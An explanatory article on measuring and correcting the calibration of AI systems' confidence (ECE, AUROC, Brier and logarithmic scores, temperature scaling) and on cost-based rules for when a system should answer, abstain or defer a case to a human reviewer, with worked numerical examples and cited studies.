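# Calibrated uncertainty in AI judgements: confidence, correctness and when to defer

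## Calibration, accuracy and telling right answers from wrong ones

Calibration is the agreement between how sure a forecaster claims to be and how often that forecaster turns out to be right. The idea comes from meteorology, where anyone can check forecasts of a "30% chance of rain" by recording how often rain follows them, and it applies to machines with little change. An automated system that diagnoses a patient, grades an essay or answers a question can attach a stated confidence to each output, giving the probability that the output is right. It can also abstain by giving no answer, or defer by passing the case to another decider, usually a person. Much of the recent work concerns language models, which developers train to predict text and then usually train further to answer questions and follow instructions.

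The usefulness of a confidence figure depends on several properties that are easily confused. Accuracy is the share of cases the system gets right, regardless of its confidence. Calibration is how closely the system's confidence matches how often it is right. If a system is calibrated, 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence are correct. A system is overconfident when its average stated confidence is higher than its accuracy or, if it answers with ranges of numbers, when those ranges are too narrow. Discrimination is how well the confidence figures separate right answers from wrong ones, however high or low the figures are overall.

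Calibration, accuracy and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones do not guarantee one another. Someone who guesses coin tosses and claims 50% confidence each time is perfectly calibrated but no more accurate than chance. A system that is right 95 times in 100 and always reports 60% is accurate but badly calibrated, because it is underconfident. A system that gave 12% to every right answer and 11% to every wrong one would separate them perfectly but would also be badly calibrated.

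### Two systems with the same accuracy

Two hypothetical systems each judge 100 cases and get 70 right. System A reports 70% confidence every time. System B reports 99% confidence on 60 cases and gets 58 of them right, then reports 90% on the other 40 and gets only 12 right. The last column shows the results if B's two confidence levels are relabelled and nothing else changes.

| | System A | System B | System B, relabelled |
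|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 70% on all 100 | 99% on 60, 90% on 40 | 97% on 60, 30% on 40 |
| Right answers | 70 | 58 + 12 | 58 + 12 |
| ECE (0 is best) | 0 | 0.254 | 0.002 |
| AUROC (1 is best) | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Brier score (0 is best) | 0.21 | 0.248 | 0.103 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of cases with similar confidence, weighted by group size. A has one group with no gap, so its ECE is 0. B was right 96.7% of the time when it reported 99%, a gap of 2.3 points, and 30% of the time when it reported 90%, a gap of 60 points. The first group holds 60% of B's cases and the second 40%, so B's ECE is 25.4 points, or 0.254.

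AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A gives every answer the same confidence, so it scores 0.5, which is chance. B's 70 right and 30 wrong answers form 2,100 possible pairs. In 1,624 of them (58 × 28), the right answer has 99% confidence and the wrong one has 90%, and in 452 the two confidences are equal. B's AUROC is therefore (1,624 + 226) / 2,100, or about 0.88.

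The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A's squared error is 0.09 for each of its 70 right answers and 0.49 for each of its 30 wrong ones, which averages 0.21. Nearly all of B's score of 0.248 comes from the 28 wrong answers at 90%, each with a squared error of 0.81.

Anyone who can refer hard cases to a competent colleague should prefer B, even though it scores worse on calibration and the Brier score. If they defer B's 40 less confident cases, 58 of the remaining 60 are right. A gives every case the same confidence, so they would have to choose 40 at random, which leaves about 42 of 60 right. The best cut-off depends on the harm from errors and the burden of referrals. B's fault is also easy to correct once noticed. Reading "99%" as 97% and "90%" as 30% lowers its Brier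 score to about 0.10, less than half of A's. No relabelling can do the same for A, because every case would still have the same confidence.

Real systems can fail on both counts at once. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, asked a small open model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, to state its confidence on 988 school mathematics problems. Its mean stated confidence was 98.8%, but it got only 65.1% right. Its AUROC was 0.548, so its stated confidence was also nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. On trivia questions the same model had a similar ECE (0.309 against 0.335) but an AUROC of 0.700. Someone who looked only at calibration would have judged the two results about equally bad, but a reader could at least have used the model's confidence on the trivia questions to decide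 which answers to check.

### Reliability diagrams, and what the grouping does

Calibration is usually shown with a reliability diagram, which groups cases by confidence, for instance into ten bands each 10 percentage points wide, and plots each group's share of right answers against its mean confidence. A calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal, and points below the diagonal mean overconfidence. A produces one point, on the diagonal at 70%, while B produces one just below the diagonal and another far below it.

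ECE is the average vertical distance from that diagonal, weighted by group size. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) also reports the largest single distance, the maximum calibration error, for uses where the worst case matters more than the average. The maximum calibration error for B is 0.60. The paper notes that the diagram does not show how many cases each point represents, so it needs a histogram beside it.

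B is overconfident at both levels, so its ECE is the same however the cases are grouped. With all 100 in one group, the gap between 95.4% mean confidence and 70% accuracy is still 0.254. For other systems, the ECE can depend on the grouping. Suppose a third system reports 81% confidence on 50 cases and gets all of them right, and 89% on another 50 and gets 35 right. With ten groups, both levels fall into the one between 80% and 90%, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so the ECE is 0. With twenty groups, the two levels fall into separate groups and the ECE is 0.19, even though the answers and confidence figures are the same.

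Using more groups creates a different problem, because each group then holds fewer cases and chance variation starts to look like miscalibration. If ten cases each have a 70% chance of being right, the share that turns out right will differ from 70% by 11 points on average. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) reports that fifteen groups of equal width is the most popular setting in the literature, and that the measured error rises with the number of groups.

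In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) drew reliability diagrams for one method of forecasting rain in Niamey, Niger, over a single season. Dividing the forecasts into 9, 10 and 11 groups produced three drastically different diagrams. They propose merging neighbouring cases until the observed frequency never falls as the forecast probability rises, so that the data determine the groups and the analyst has nothing to choose.

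Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, restate a proof that no method can estimate the true ECE to a guaranteed accuracy, however large the sample, without some assumption about how smoothly errors vary with confidence. They propose a substitute that doesn't require grouping the cases. It sorts them by confidence and multiplies the two errors (outcome minus confidence) in each neighbouring pair. The products average out to zero if the system is calibrated, but if it is overconfident in some region, neighbours there tend to err in the same direction and the average is positive. The substitute's expected value never exceeds the true squared calibration error, though it can fall well below it when errors vary sharply between nearby confidence levels.

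An expected calibration error (ECE) is hard to interpret without the number of groups and the number of cases, and a small difference in ECE between two systems deserves little weight.

### The Brier score and honest reporting

The Brier score avoids grouping and is much older. Glenn Brier of the United States Weather Bureau introduced it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to "hedge", that is, to forecast something other than what they believed in order to get a better score. His version adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2, twice the modern yes/no form. Ten actual forecasts in his paper, covering three occasions with rain and seven without, scored 0.19. A forecaster who could not tell one day from another and wrote 30% every time would have scored 0.42. Half of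 that is 0.21, the same as System A's score, because A faces the same 70/30 split and also cannot tell cases apart.

Brier also compared forecast probabilities with observed frequencies in a table, effectively an early reliability diagram. When the forecaster put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained about half the time.

Hedging raises a forecaster's expected penalty. Suppose the forecaster believes the probability is p and reports q. The expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The report does not affect the first term, and the second is zero only when q equals p, so only the honest report minimises the expected penalty. For a forecaster who believes the probability is 70%, the expected penalty is 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%.

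If the score used the plain difference instead of the squared difference, an honest forecast of 70% would have an expected penalty of 0.42 and a bold forecast of 100% only 0.30, so forecasters would do better by exaggerating. A scoring rule is proper if reporting the probability you believe gives the best expected score, and Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call it strictly proper if every other report does worse. Dimitriadis and colleagues explain that counting errors is proper but not strictly proper, because it only registers which side of 50% the forecast was on. A forecaster who believes 51% can therefore report 99% without a worse expected score.

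The logarithmic score is the other common strictly proper rule. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. It differs from the Brier score mainly in how it treats confident mistakes, as Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) note when comparing measures in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Evaluating Large Language Model Confidence*. The Brier penalty for a wrong answer is 0.98 at 99% confidence and barely higher at 99.99%, since it can never exceed 1. The logarithmic penalty doubles from 4.6 to 9.2 and has no upper limit. Among public forecasting sites, Good Judgement Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus the logarithmic one, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025).

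A single overall score can hide what is wrong, but the Brier score can be split into three parts: a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for discrimination, plus a term for the difficulty of the cases, which does not depend on the confidence figures. For A the sum is 0 − 0 + 0.21, or 0.21. For B it is 0.1443 − 0.1067 + 0.21, or 0.2476. B's credit for telling cases apart is large, but its penalty for badly labelled confidence is larger. Relabelling removes almost all of the penalty and leaves the credit unchanged.

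### Where the figures come from, and how to correct them

A confidence figure for a language model's answer can come from four places.

- The model's own output probabilities: it assigns a probability to each successive piece of text, and the product over the whole answer serves as a measure of confidence.
- A figure that the model states when the user asks for one.
- Agreement among repeated answers to the same question, which semantic entropy refines by comparing meanings instead of wordings.
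- A separate trained predictor, such as the probes and added "uncertainty heads" that *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) surveys, which estimates the chance that the answer is right.

These can disagree, and each has a weakness. Long answers get low output probabilities simply because they are long, and a model that repeats the same mistake five times shows perfect agreement. The choice can matter a good deal. On the school mathematics problems, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.548, while Hobelsberger and colleagues got 0.838 from the same model's output probabilities, though on a smaller sample of 500.

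Interest in calibration revived in machine learning after Guo and colleagues compared older and newer neural networks. On a standard test with 100 kinds of image, a five-layer network of 1990s design had a mean confidence close to its accuracy. A 110-layer network made fewer errors, but its confidence was well above its accuracy, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.53%. Guo and colleagues suggest, without claiming to have proved it, that this happens because training continues after the network classifies almost all its training examples correctly, when the easiest way to lower the training penalty is to raise its confidence. In one run, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the network's probabilities got worse.

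The correction they recommend, temperature scaling, has one adjustable number, T. A network normally turns its raw scores for the possible answers into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the total of the exponentials. Temperature scaling first divides every raw score by T. A T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. To choose T, one tries different values on labelled cases not used in training and keeps the value that gives the best logarithmic score. Dividing by T doesn't change which score is highest, so the answers and the accuracy stay the same. For the 110-layer network, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) describes it as arguably the most common calibration method. It assumes that later cases resemble the ones used to choose T. Under distribution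 shift, when they do not, the chosen value may no longer suit them.

Temperature scaling does not change how a yes/no classifier ranks cases by confidence. With two possible answers, confidence depends only on the gap between their raw scores. A gap of 4.6 corresponds to 99% confidence and a gap of 2.2 to 90%. Setting T to 2 halves the gaps to 2.3 and 1.1, which correspond to 91% and 75%. The case with the larger gap still has the larger gap, so the AUROC and the order in which one would defer cases stay the same.

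The same arithmetic shows that temperature scaling could not have repaired System B. If we treat B's figures as yes/no probabilities that its answers are right, dividing the gap can move 90% towards 50% but never below it, and the correct figure was 30%. Platt scaling, the older method that temperature scaling descends from, also adds an adjustable constant, which would be enough to make the correction.

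With three or more possible answers, changing the temperature can change the order of the cases, because confidence then depends on several gaps at once. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) gives an example in which the first of two cases has higher confidence at T = 1 (0.576 against 0.512) but lower confidence at T = 3 (0.411 against 0.428). Such swaps seem to help little in practice. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, tested classifiers that may abstain and found that temperature scaling improved calibration without improving the ranking. Improving the ranking requires a score that draws on more information about each case, or on several models. Some corrections even make the ranking worse. Histogram binning replaces each confidence figure with the success rate of its group, which leaves perhaps ten distinct values, and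 it lowered the AUROC in the experiments of *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024).

### What calibration leaves open

Calibration is a property of a set of cases. One wrong answer given at 80% confidence is no evidence of bad calibration, and a calibrated system's 80% is not necessarily the best figure anyone could have given for that case. Suppose A and B had faced the same 100 cases and been right on the same ones. A's 70% is perfectly calibrated over all 100, but A is right on 30% of the 40 cases that B marks as less certain and on 97% of the other 60. A person whose case is among the 40 gets a badly misleading number from A, even though A's ECE is 0. The same can happen with groups of patients or defendants.

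An average can also hide overconfidence at one stage of a task. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) studied agents, which are language models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or code editor. The agents' overconfidence appeared only late in the run, and was concealed when confidence measurements from all points in the run were averaged together.

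Combining calibrated figures for the parts of a task does not always give a calibrated figure for the whole. Lin and colleagues give the example of a two-step task in which each step succeeds half the time, and the system correctly reports 50% for each. Multiplying gives 25% for the whole task. But with the same calibrated step figures, the true figure is 50% if a single coin toss decides both steps so that they succeed or fail together, and 0 if one step succeeds on heads and the other on tails.

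A probability also doesn't show what kind of uncertainty it reflects. Someone who missed last Saturday's football match should put the chance of heads at 50% both for the coin toss that opened it and for a coin that nobody has tossed yet. Statisticians call the uncertainty about the past toss epistemic, because more information would remove it. They call the uncertainty about the future toss aleatoric, because for practical purposes no information will remove it.

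One way to separate reducible from irreducible uncertainty is to compare the answers of several plausible models. If each gives 50%, the uncertainty seems to lie in the case itself. If half give 100% and half give 0%, the average is still 50%, but all the uncertainty comes from the models' disagreement, and more data could settle it. A language model in use, though, is normally one fixed model, so there is no disagreement to measure. As Lin and colleagues point out, applying the formal calculation to it classifies all uncertainty as irreducible, including uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge. Whether uncertainty is reducible also depends on what a system can do. The uncertainty in a noisy reading from an unreliable source is irreducible if the system must answer at once, but a system that can query the source again can reduce it.

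The two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. If a request has several valid readings, it makes sense to ask the person which one they meant, whereas a missing fact can be looked up or left to someone who knows it.

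## The decision to answer, abstain or hand over

The most basic use of a confidence figure is to decide whether the system should settle a case. How high the confidence must be depends on the harm a mistake would do and on what happens to the cases the system doesn't settle.

### Chow's rule and the deferral threshold

The standard rule for when to abstain came from work on character-recognition machines. Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions and looked for the recognition system with the lowest expected loss. The rejection rule he described in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) is now named after him. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0 and a rejection has a fixed loss c. If the system's probability of being right is p, answering has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the system should reject the case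 when 1 − p is at least c. If c is 0.2, it should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. Any probability above that threshold leads to the same decision, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out for 88% and 96%.

A fixed cost describes a machine that stops and leaves a blank. When a person takes over, the cost has two parts, because the review takes time and the reviewer may also be wrong. Let L be the cost of a wrong decision, d the cost of a review and h the probability that the reviewer gets this case wrong. If the system decides, the expected loss is (1 − p)L. If it defers, the expected loss is d + hL. Deferring is therefore cheaper when

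(1 − p)L > d + hL,

which rearranges to

p < 1 − h − d/L.

This is Chow's rule with c equal to h + d/L. If a wrong decision costs 1,000, a review costs 50 and the reviewer errs on 10% of such cases, the threshold is 1 − 0.10 − 0.05, or 0.85. If the reviewer errs on 30%, the threshold falls to 0.65, because handing over prevents fewer mistakes. It also falls to 0.65 if the reviewer still errs on 10% but a wrong decision costs only 200, because the review then costs a quarter as much as the mistake it might prevent.

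### What overconfidence costs

Suppose a system reports 90% confidence on a group of cases but gets only 60% of them right. Under the first set of figures, the threshold is 0.85, so the system answers the cases itself. The expected loss per case is 100 based on its reported confidence, but 400 based on its actual accuracy. Handing the cases over would have reduced the expected loss to 150 per case, made up of 50 for the review and 100 for the reviewer's mistakes.

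Underconfidence does less harm here. A system that reports 60% confidence but is right 90% of the time defers, at a loss of 150, when deciding would have lost 100 on average, so it loses an extra 50. In general, choosing wrongly between deciding and deferring adds an average loss of L times the distance between the true probability of being right and the threshold. With the threshold at 0.85, underconfidence can add at most 150 per case and overconfidence up to 850.

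The table below applies the same costs to Systems A and B from the previous section. A reported 70% confidence in each of its 100 cases. B reported 99% confidence in 60 cases, with 2 errors, and 90% in the other 40, with 28 errors. Relabelling changed B's confidence levels to 97% and 30%.

| | System A | System B | System B, relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases it decides | 0 | 100 | 60 |
| Its errors | 0 | 30 | 2 |
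| Cases it defers | 100 | 0 | 40 |
| Total expected loss | 15,000 | 30,000 | 8,000 |

A hands every case to a person because its confidence is always below the threshold. B's inflated confidence figures put every case above the threshold, so B answers them all, at twice A's cost. Once those figures are corrected, B costs about half as much as A.

### Answer rate against error rate

Nobody can put a number on L in many applications. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of an autopilot that must decide when to disengage. It uses selective prediction instead, which leaves costs out and describes a system by how often it answers and how often those answers are wrong. Raising the confidence threshold usually lowers both rates. Plotting one rate against the other for every possible threshold gives a curve that *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks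 for Selective Classification* (2024) credits to El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010). They studied the special case in which a system can avoid all errors by abstaining often enough.

The curve has diminishing returns. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) restates Chow's result that, for an ideal system, the curve's slope at any point equals the rejection threshold there, with errors counted as a share of all cases. For example, while the system is rejecting cases with a 40% chance of error, ten more rejections remove about four errors. Once it reaches cases with a 5% chance of error, twenty more rejections remove about one.

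Geifman and El-Yaniv showed how to choose a point on the curve for a trained network. The user sets a limit on the error rate, and a search over labelled cases finds a threshold that should keep errors within that limit with a probability of 99.9%. They tested this on a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes and gets 93.5% right when it answers every case. The network answered 96.0% of the test images with a limit of 5% errors, 84.7% with a limit of 2%, and 78.6% with a limit of 1%. The error rate stayed below the limit each time.

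The curve also depends on which confidence measure is used to rank the cases. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two measures at an answer rate of 60% on ImageNet, a much harder test with photographs of many kinds of object. The error rate was 10% when they ranked images by the probability the network gave its top class, and more than 20% when they used a measure based on running the network repeatedly with random parts switched off.

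One can therefore set a penalty for abstaining, a limit on errors or a minimum answer rate. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that all three lead to the same kind of rule: answer the cases whose expected loss is below a threshold, reject those above it, and if necessary decide at random for those exactly on it. But the threshold differs between the three, and a limit on errors can set it at a surprising value.

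Suppose the owner of the relabelled System B wants as many answers as possible with no more than 10% of them wrong. The 60 confident cases contain only 2 errors, so the system can also answer one in six of the 40 doubtful cases, chosen at random, before the error rate reaches 10%. Each of those extra answers has a 70% chance of being wrong. With the costs used earlier, that is an expected loss of 700, compared with 150 for handing the case over. A limit on the average error rate allows these bad decisions because the easy cases offset them, whereas a cost per case would lead the system to hand the doubtful cases over.

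### When the reviewer is the weaker judge

When a model rejects a case, someone usually still has to decide it, though most work on selective prediction treats the case as finished. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) emphasises this later decision, using the example of a model that detects melanoma and passes doubtful cases to a doctor. The model is poor at recognising melanomas that lack pigment, so a rule based on its confidence would defer them. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. Conversely, if the doctor knows a disease well, the model should defer even when it is fairly sure.

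In the threshold formula, h must therefore vary from case to case. For example, a system might be 75% sure on each of two cases, with L at 1,000 and d at 50. The reviewer errs on 5% of cases like the first and 40% of cases like the second. Deciding either case has an expected loss of 250, while deferring has an expected loss of 100 for the first and 450 for the second. The best policy defers the first and decides the second, for a total expected loss of 350. A threshold on the machine's confidence treats the two cases alike, so the total is 500 if the system decides both and 550 if it defers both. Better calibration would not help, because the 75% is already correct.

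Madras and colleagues call their approach learning to defer. Training penalizes the model for its own errors on cases it keeps and for the decision-maker's errors on cases it passes on, so it learns to route each case to whoever is likely to do better. They prove that ordinary rejection is the special case in which the decision-maker has the same loss on every case. The approach also matters for fairness, because if the decision-maker is biased against some group, a less biased model should defer that group's cases less often.

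Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the rule that minimises errors. The system should defer when its probability of being right is no higher than the expert's, which is the formula above with free reviews. Their training method adds a "defer" output to the model's possible answers. It rewards the correct answer on every training case, and also rewards deferral on cases that the expert got right.

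A simpler approach is to train the model as usual, train a second model to predict when the expert is right, and compare the first model's probability of being right with the expert's. Mozannar and Sontag grant that this leads to the right decisions if the models are flexible enough to learn the true probabilities, but it can fail when they are not. In their example, the cases fall into two groups. The expert is perfect on the larger group, and the model can only draw a straight boundary between its two possible answers. If the model is trained on all the cases, its boundary is a compromise between the groups and will probably classify neither well. Training it together with the deferral rule lets it leave the larger group to the expert and fit its boundary to the smaller one. How much joint training helps in practice therefore depends on how far the model falls short of the best predictions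 the data would allow.

### Limited reviewer time

The formula assumes that a reviewer is available whenever one is worth paying for. Often, though, reviewers can only get through a limited number of cases in a day. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) addresses this situation, in which nobody can say precisely what an abstention costs but the number of abstentions is capped. If L and h are the same for every case, the solution is to hand over the cases the system is least confident about until the reviewers' time runs out.

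The shortage has the same effect as raising the cost of a review. Suppose the relabelled System B can send only 20 of its 40 doubtful cases for review. Each case it keeps costs 700, compared with 150 if reviewed, so one more review slot would save 550. Adding 550 to the original 50 raises d to 600, and the formula then gives a threshold of 0.30, which is the confidence on the cases competing for the last slot.

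When the cost of an error, L, varies between cases, review slots should go to the cases with the largest expected saving, (1 − p − h)L − d, rather than those with the lowest confidence, p. Suppose a review costs d = 50 and the reviewer is wrong h = 10% of the time. If the system is 60% sure of a case and an error costs 1,000, the expected cost is 400 if the system decides and 150 if it defers, so review saves 250. If it is 80% sure and an error costs 5,000, the expected costs are 1,000 and 550, so review saves 450. The second case should go to the reviewer first, although the system is surer of it.

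### Conformal prediction, step by step

All these rules need p to be right, and the previous section gave many reasons to doubt that it is. Conformal prediction uses a system's errors on past cases to turn any estimate into a range, or any classification into a set of possible answers, with a known chance of containing the truth. Its usual form, split conformal prediction, works with any model.

Suppose that a system estimates how many hours a job will take.

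1. Collect 99 finished jobs that played no part in training the system.
2. For each job, compute an error score. Here it is the distance between the estimated and the actual number of hours.
3. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest. Say it is 6 hours.
4. For a new job, report the estimate plus or minus that limit. An estimate of 20 hours becomes a range of 14 to 26.

The range contains the true figure with a probability of at least 90%. If the new job is no different in kind from the 99 old ones, its unknown error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked from smallest to largest. It therefore has a 90 in 100 chance of taking one of the first 90 places, which are within the limit. This guarantee doesn't depend on how the model works or how its errors are distributed, though a poor model gets wider ranges than a good one.

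"No different in kind" means that the 100 cases are exchangeable, so every ordering of them is equally probable. The 90% is an average over new cases and over the draw of the 99 old ones. For any particular 99, if the jobs are independent, the share of new ranges that contain the truth is typically within about three percentage points of 90%. The guarantee does not hold separately for each job or type of job. If 80% of jobs are small and their ranges contain the truth 97% of the time, the ranges for the remaining large jobs could contain it only 62% of the time and the overall figure would still be 90%.

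Distribution shift violates the argument's only assumption. Suppose the work changes and every error doubles. The limit is still 6 hours, so the range now contains the true value only for jobs whose error would previously have been 3 hours or less. If 60 of the 99 old errors were that small, coverage drops to about 60%, and the procedure doesn't show the drop until the new jobs are finished.

For classification, the score can be 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label, and the output is the set of all labels whose score is within the limit. If the system acts only when the set holds a single label and defers the rest, the 90% does not carry over to the cases it acts on. For example, out of 100 cases, 50 might have two-label sets that always contain the correct label, and 50 might have single-label sets, of which 40 are right. The sets then contain the correct label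 in 90% of all cases, but the system is wrong in 20% of the cases it decides. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) argues for this reason that a system which either gives one answer or abstains needs a guarantee on the error rate among its answers.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) explains that a related method, conformal abstention, limits the overall chance that the system releases a wrong answer. It does not limit the share of released answers that are wrong. If a system answers 20 out of 100 questions and gets 8 of them wrong, the overall chance is 8%, but 40% of the answers its users read are false.

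### Certified thresholds

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) presents a procedure that directly limits the error rate among the questions a model answers. The procedure takes a set of questions with known answers and tries every confidence level as a threshold. For each one, it counts how many questions the model would have answered and how many of those it got wrong, then computes the highest true error rate compatible with those counts. It picks the lowest threshold for which this upper limit is within the error rate the user will accept. If no threshold qualifies, the system defers every question.

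The arithmetic is easiest when there are no errors. If the true error rate were 10%, the chance of 29 right answers in a row would be 0.9 to the power of 29, or 4.7%. So 29 answers without an error rule out an error rate of 10% or more with 95% confidence. But someone who tries 20 thresholds has 20 chances to get such a run by luck, so the procedure divides the permitted 5% among them. At 0.25% each, it takes 57 answers without an error to reach the same conclusion.

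Shen applied the procedure to eleven open models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using school science questions and questions designed around popular misconceptions. Each model stated an answer and a confidence figure, and Shen used 200 questions of each type to choose the threshold. With an error budget of 20%, the procedure found a threshold for only 3 of the 22 combinations of model and question type.

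| Model and questions | Right if it answers everything | Answer rate at the threshold | Errors among its answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, science | 91.8% | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science | 87.9% | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, misconceptions | 78.5% | 43.6% | 14.2% |

On the science questions, both models were already well within the error budget, so the certificate mainly confirmed that they were accurate enough without deferral. Deferral made the difference only on the misconceptions, where more than half of the questions had to be deferred. With a budget of 10%, no combination qualified. Qwen2.5-14B had a true error rate of about 8% on the science questions, but 200 examples are too few to distinguish 8% from 10% with the required confidence. Failure to qualify is therefore weak evidence that a model is unsafe. Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters got 89.2% of the science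 questions right and still received no threshold at the 20% budget.

The guarantee is that in at least 95% of draws of the 200 questions, the procedure either refuses or picks a threshold whose true error rate is within the budget. That error rate is an average over all the questions the model goes on to answer, so the guarantee doesn't apply to any particular question or topic. The proof assumes that past and future questions are independent draws from the same source, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability. Dong and Shinnou, who have a similar procedure for free-text answers, state exchangeability as their assumption, but their proof also relies on independence.

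Shen also tested what happens when the questions come from a different source. Five models answered the questions about misconceptions using thresholds suited to a 20% error budget on the science questions. All five exceeded the budget, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters still answered 96% of the questions and got about half of them wrong.

### Scoring confidence by the decisions it supports

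A certificate concerns one system with one error budget. Comparing models for users with different needs requires a score that covers many thresholds, and Wu and colleagues propose the Behavioral Alignment Score. For a user with threshold t, a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). This penalty makes answering worthwhile exactly when the probability of being right is at least t. A mistake loses 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 5.7 points at a threshold of 0.85.

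The score assumes that each user answers when the model's stated confidence s is at least a threshold t and abstains otherwise, and it averages the result over all thresholds from 0 to 1. A right answer earns s, and a wrong one earns s + ln(1 − s). Raising the confidence from 90% to 99% increases the reward only from 0.90 to 0.99, but it takes the penalty from −1.40 to −3.62.

If the true probability is p, the expected score is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s), which is highest when s equals p. A model therefore does best on average by reporting its confidence honestly, as with the Brier score. A model that is right 60% of the time scores 0.23 on average if it reports 60%. If it reports 90%, it scores −0.02, slightly less than a model that never answers. The two systems with the same accuracy rank in the same order as in the cost table: 0.34 for A, 0.22 for B and 0.53 for B relabelled.

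The new Behavioral Alignment Score can distinguish models that perform almost equally on other measures. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, Wu and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 and Mistral's medium-sized model had almost the same expected calibration error (68.1% and 68.8%) and almost the same trade-off between answers and errors. But their Behavioral Alignment Scores were −2.97 and −1.26. Llama gave more of its wrong answers with confidence close to 100%, so users with strict confidence thresholds would have accepted them.

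How harshly the score treats such answers is a design choice. Terven and colleagues score decisions with the same kind of threshold on a different scale: a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. Both scales lead each user to the same decision. But averaging Terven and colleagues' score over all thresholds gives half the Brier score with its sign reversed, plus a term that doesn't depend on the stated confidence. The Brier penalty for a single mistake never exceeds 1. The Behavioral Alignment Score has no such ceiling because it fixes the reward for a right answer at 1 and lets the penalty grow without limit as t approaches 1. That suits applications in which one confident mistake can outweigh any number of successes. The score also assumes that all thresholds are equally common, but Wu and colleagues provide a version with adjustable weights for users who know which thresholds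 matter to them.

### Disputed costs, unmeasured reviewers and uninformative confidence

Only the ratio of d to L enters the deferral formula, so people don't have to agree on each cost separately. They can also work out the effect of a disagreement before resolving it. Both points help answer the most common objection to the formula, which is that nobody agrees on the costs. Suppose that a review costs 50, the reviewer errs on 10% of cases, and estimates of L range from 500 to 2,500. The threshold then lies between 0.80 and 0.88. The disagreement hardly matters if few cases fall in that range, but if a third of them do, the people who bear the costs have to settle it.

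Setting an error limit or a review quota instead still means weighing the cost of a mistake against the cost of a review, because either one leads to a threshold, and every threshold implies a ratio between the two costs. With the same reviewer, a threshold of 0.80 implies that a mistake costs ten times as much as a review, and a threshold of 0.95 implies that reviews have a negative cost. The higher threshold makes sense only if a mistake by the system does more harm than the same mistake by a person. Some people may well believe this, but they should then use different values of L for the system's mistakes and the person's.

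Different kinds of mistake, such as missing a fault and raising a false alarm, can also lead to different losses. Comparing expected losses still works, but a single threshold on p is no longer enough. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) proposes separate limits on how many positive and how many negative cases a classifier may reject, which doesn't require knowing the losses. Errors in the probabilities can be another reason to treat the classes separately. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when such errors are present, and recommends a threshold for each class.

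The reviewer's error rate, h, is the weakest input. Measuring it requires the reviewer's decisions on the kind of case the system defers, and the true answers to those cases must later become known. Madras and colleagues found real decision data so hard to obtain that they simulated their reviewers, and Mozannar and Sontag used synthetic experts for their chest X-rays. An average over all cases may understate h for deferred cases, because cases that are hard for a machine may be hard for people too. If the reviewer errs on 30% of System B's 40 doubtful cases instead of 10%, the total loss after relabelling doubles from 8,000 to 16,000. Deferral is still right for those cases, since B would get 70% of them wrong. But where the system is 80% sure, deferring to a reviewer who errs 30% of the time raises the expected loss from 200 to 350, and a threshold of 0.85, based on an h of 10%, would still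 hand the case over. Sending reviewers a random sample of cases, whatever the system's confidence, would give an estimate of h for both easy and hard cases.

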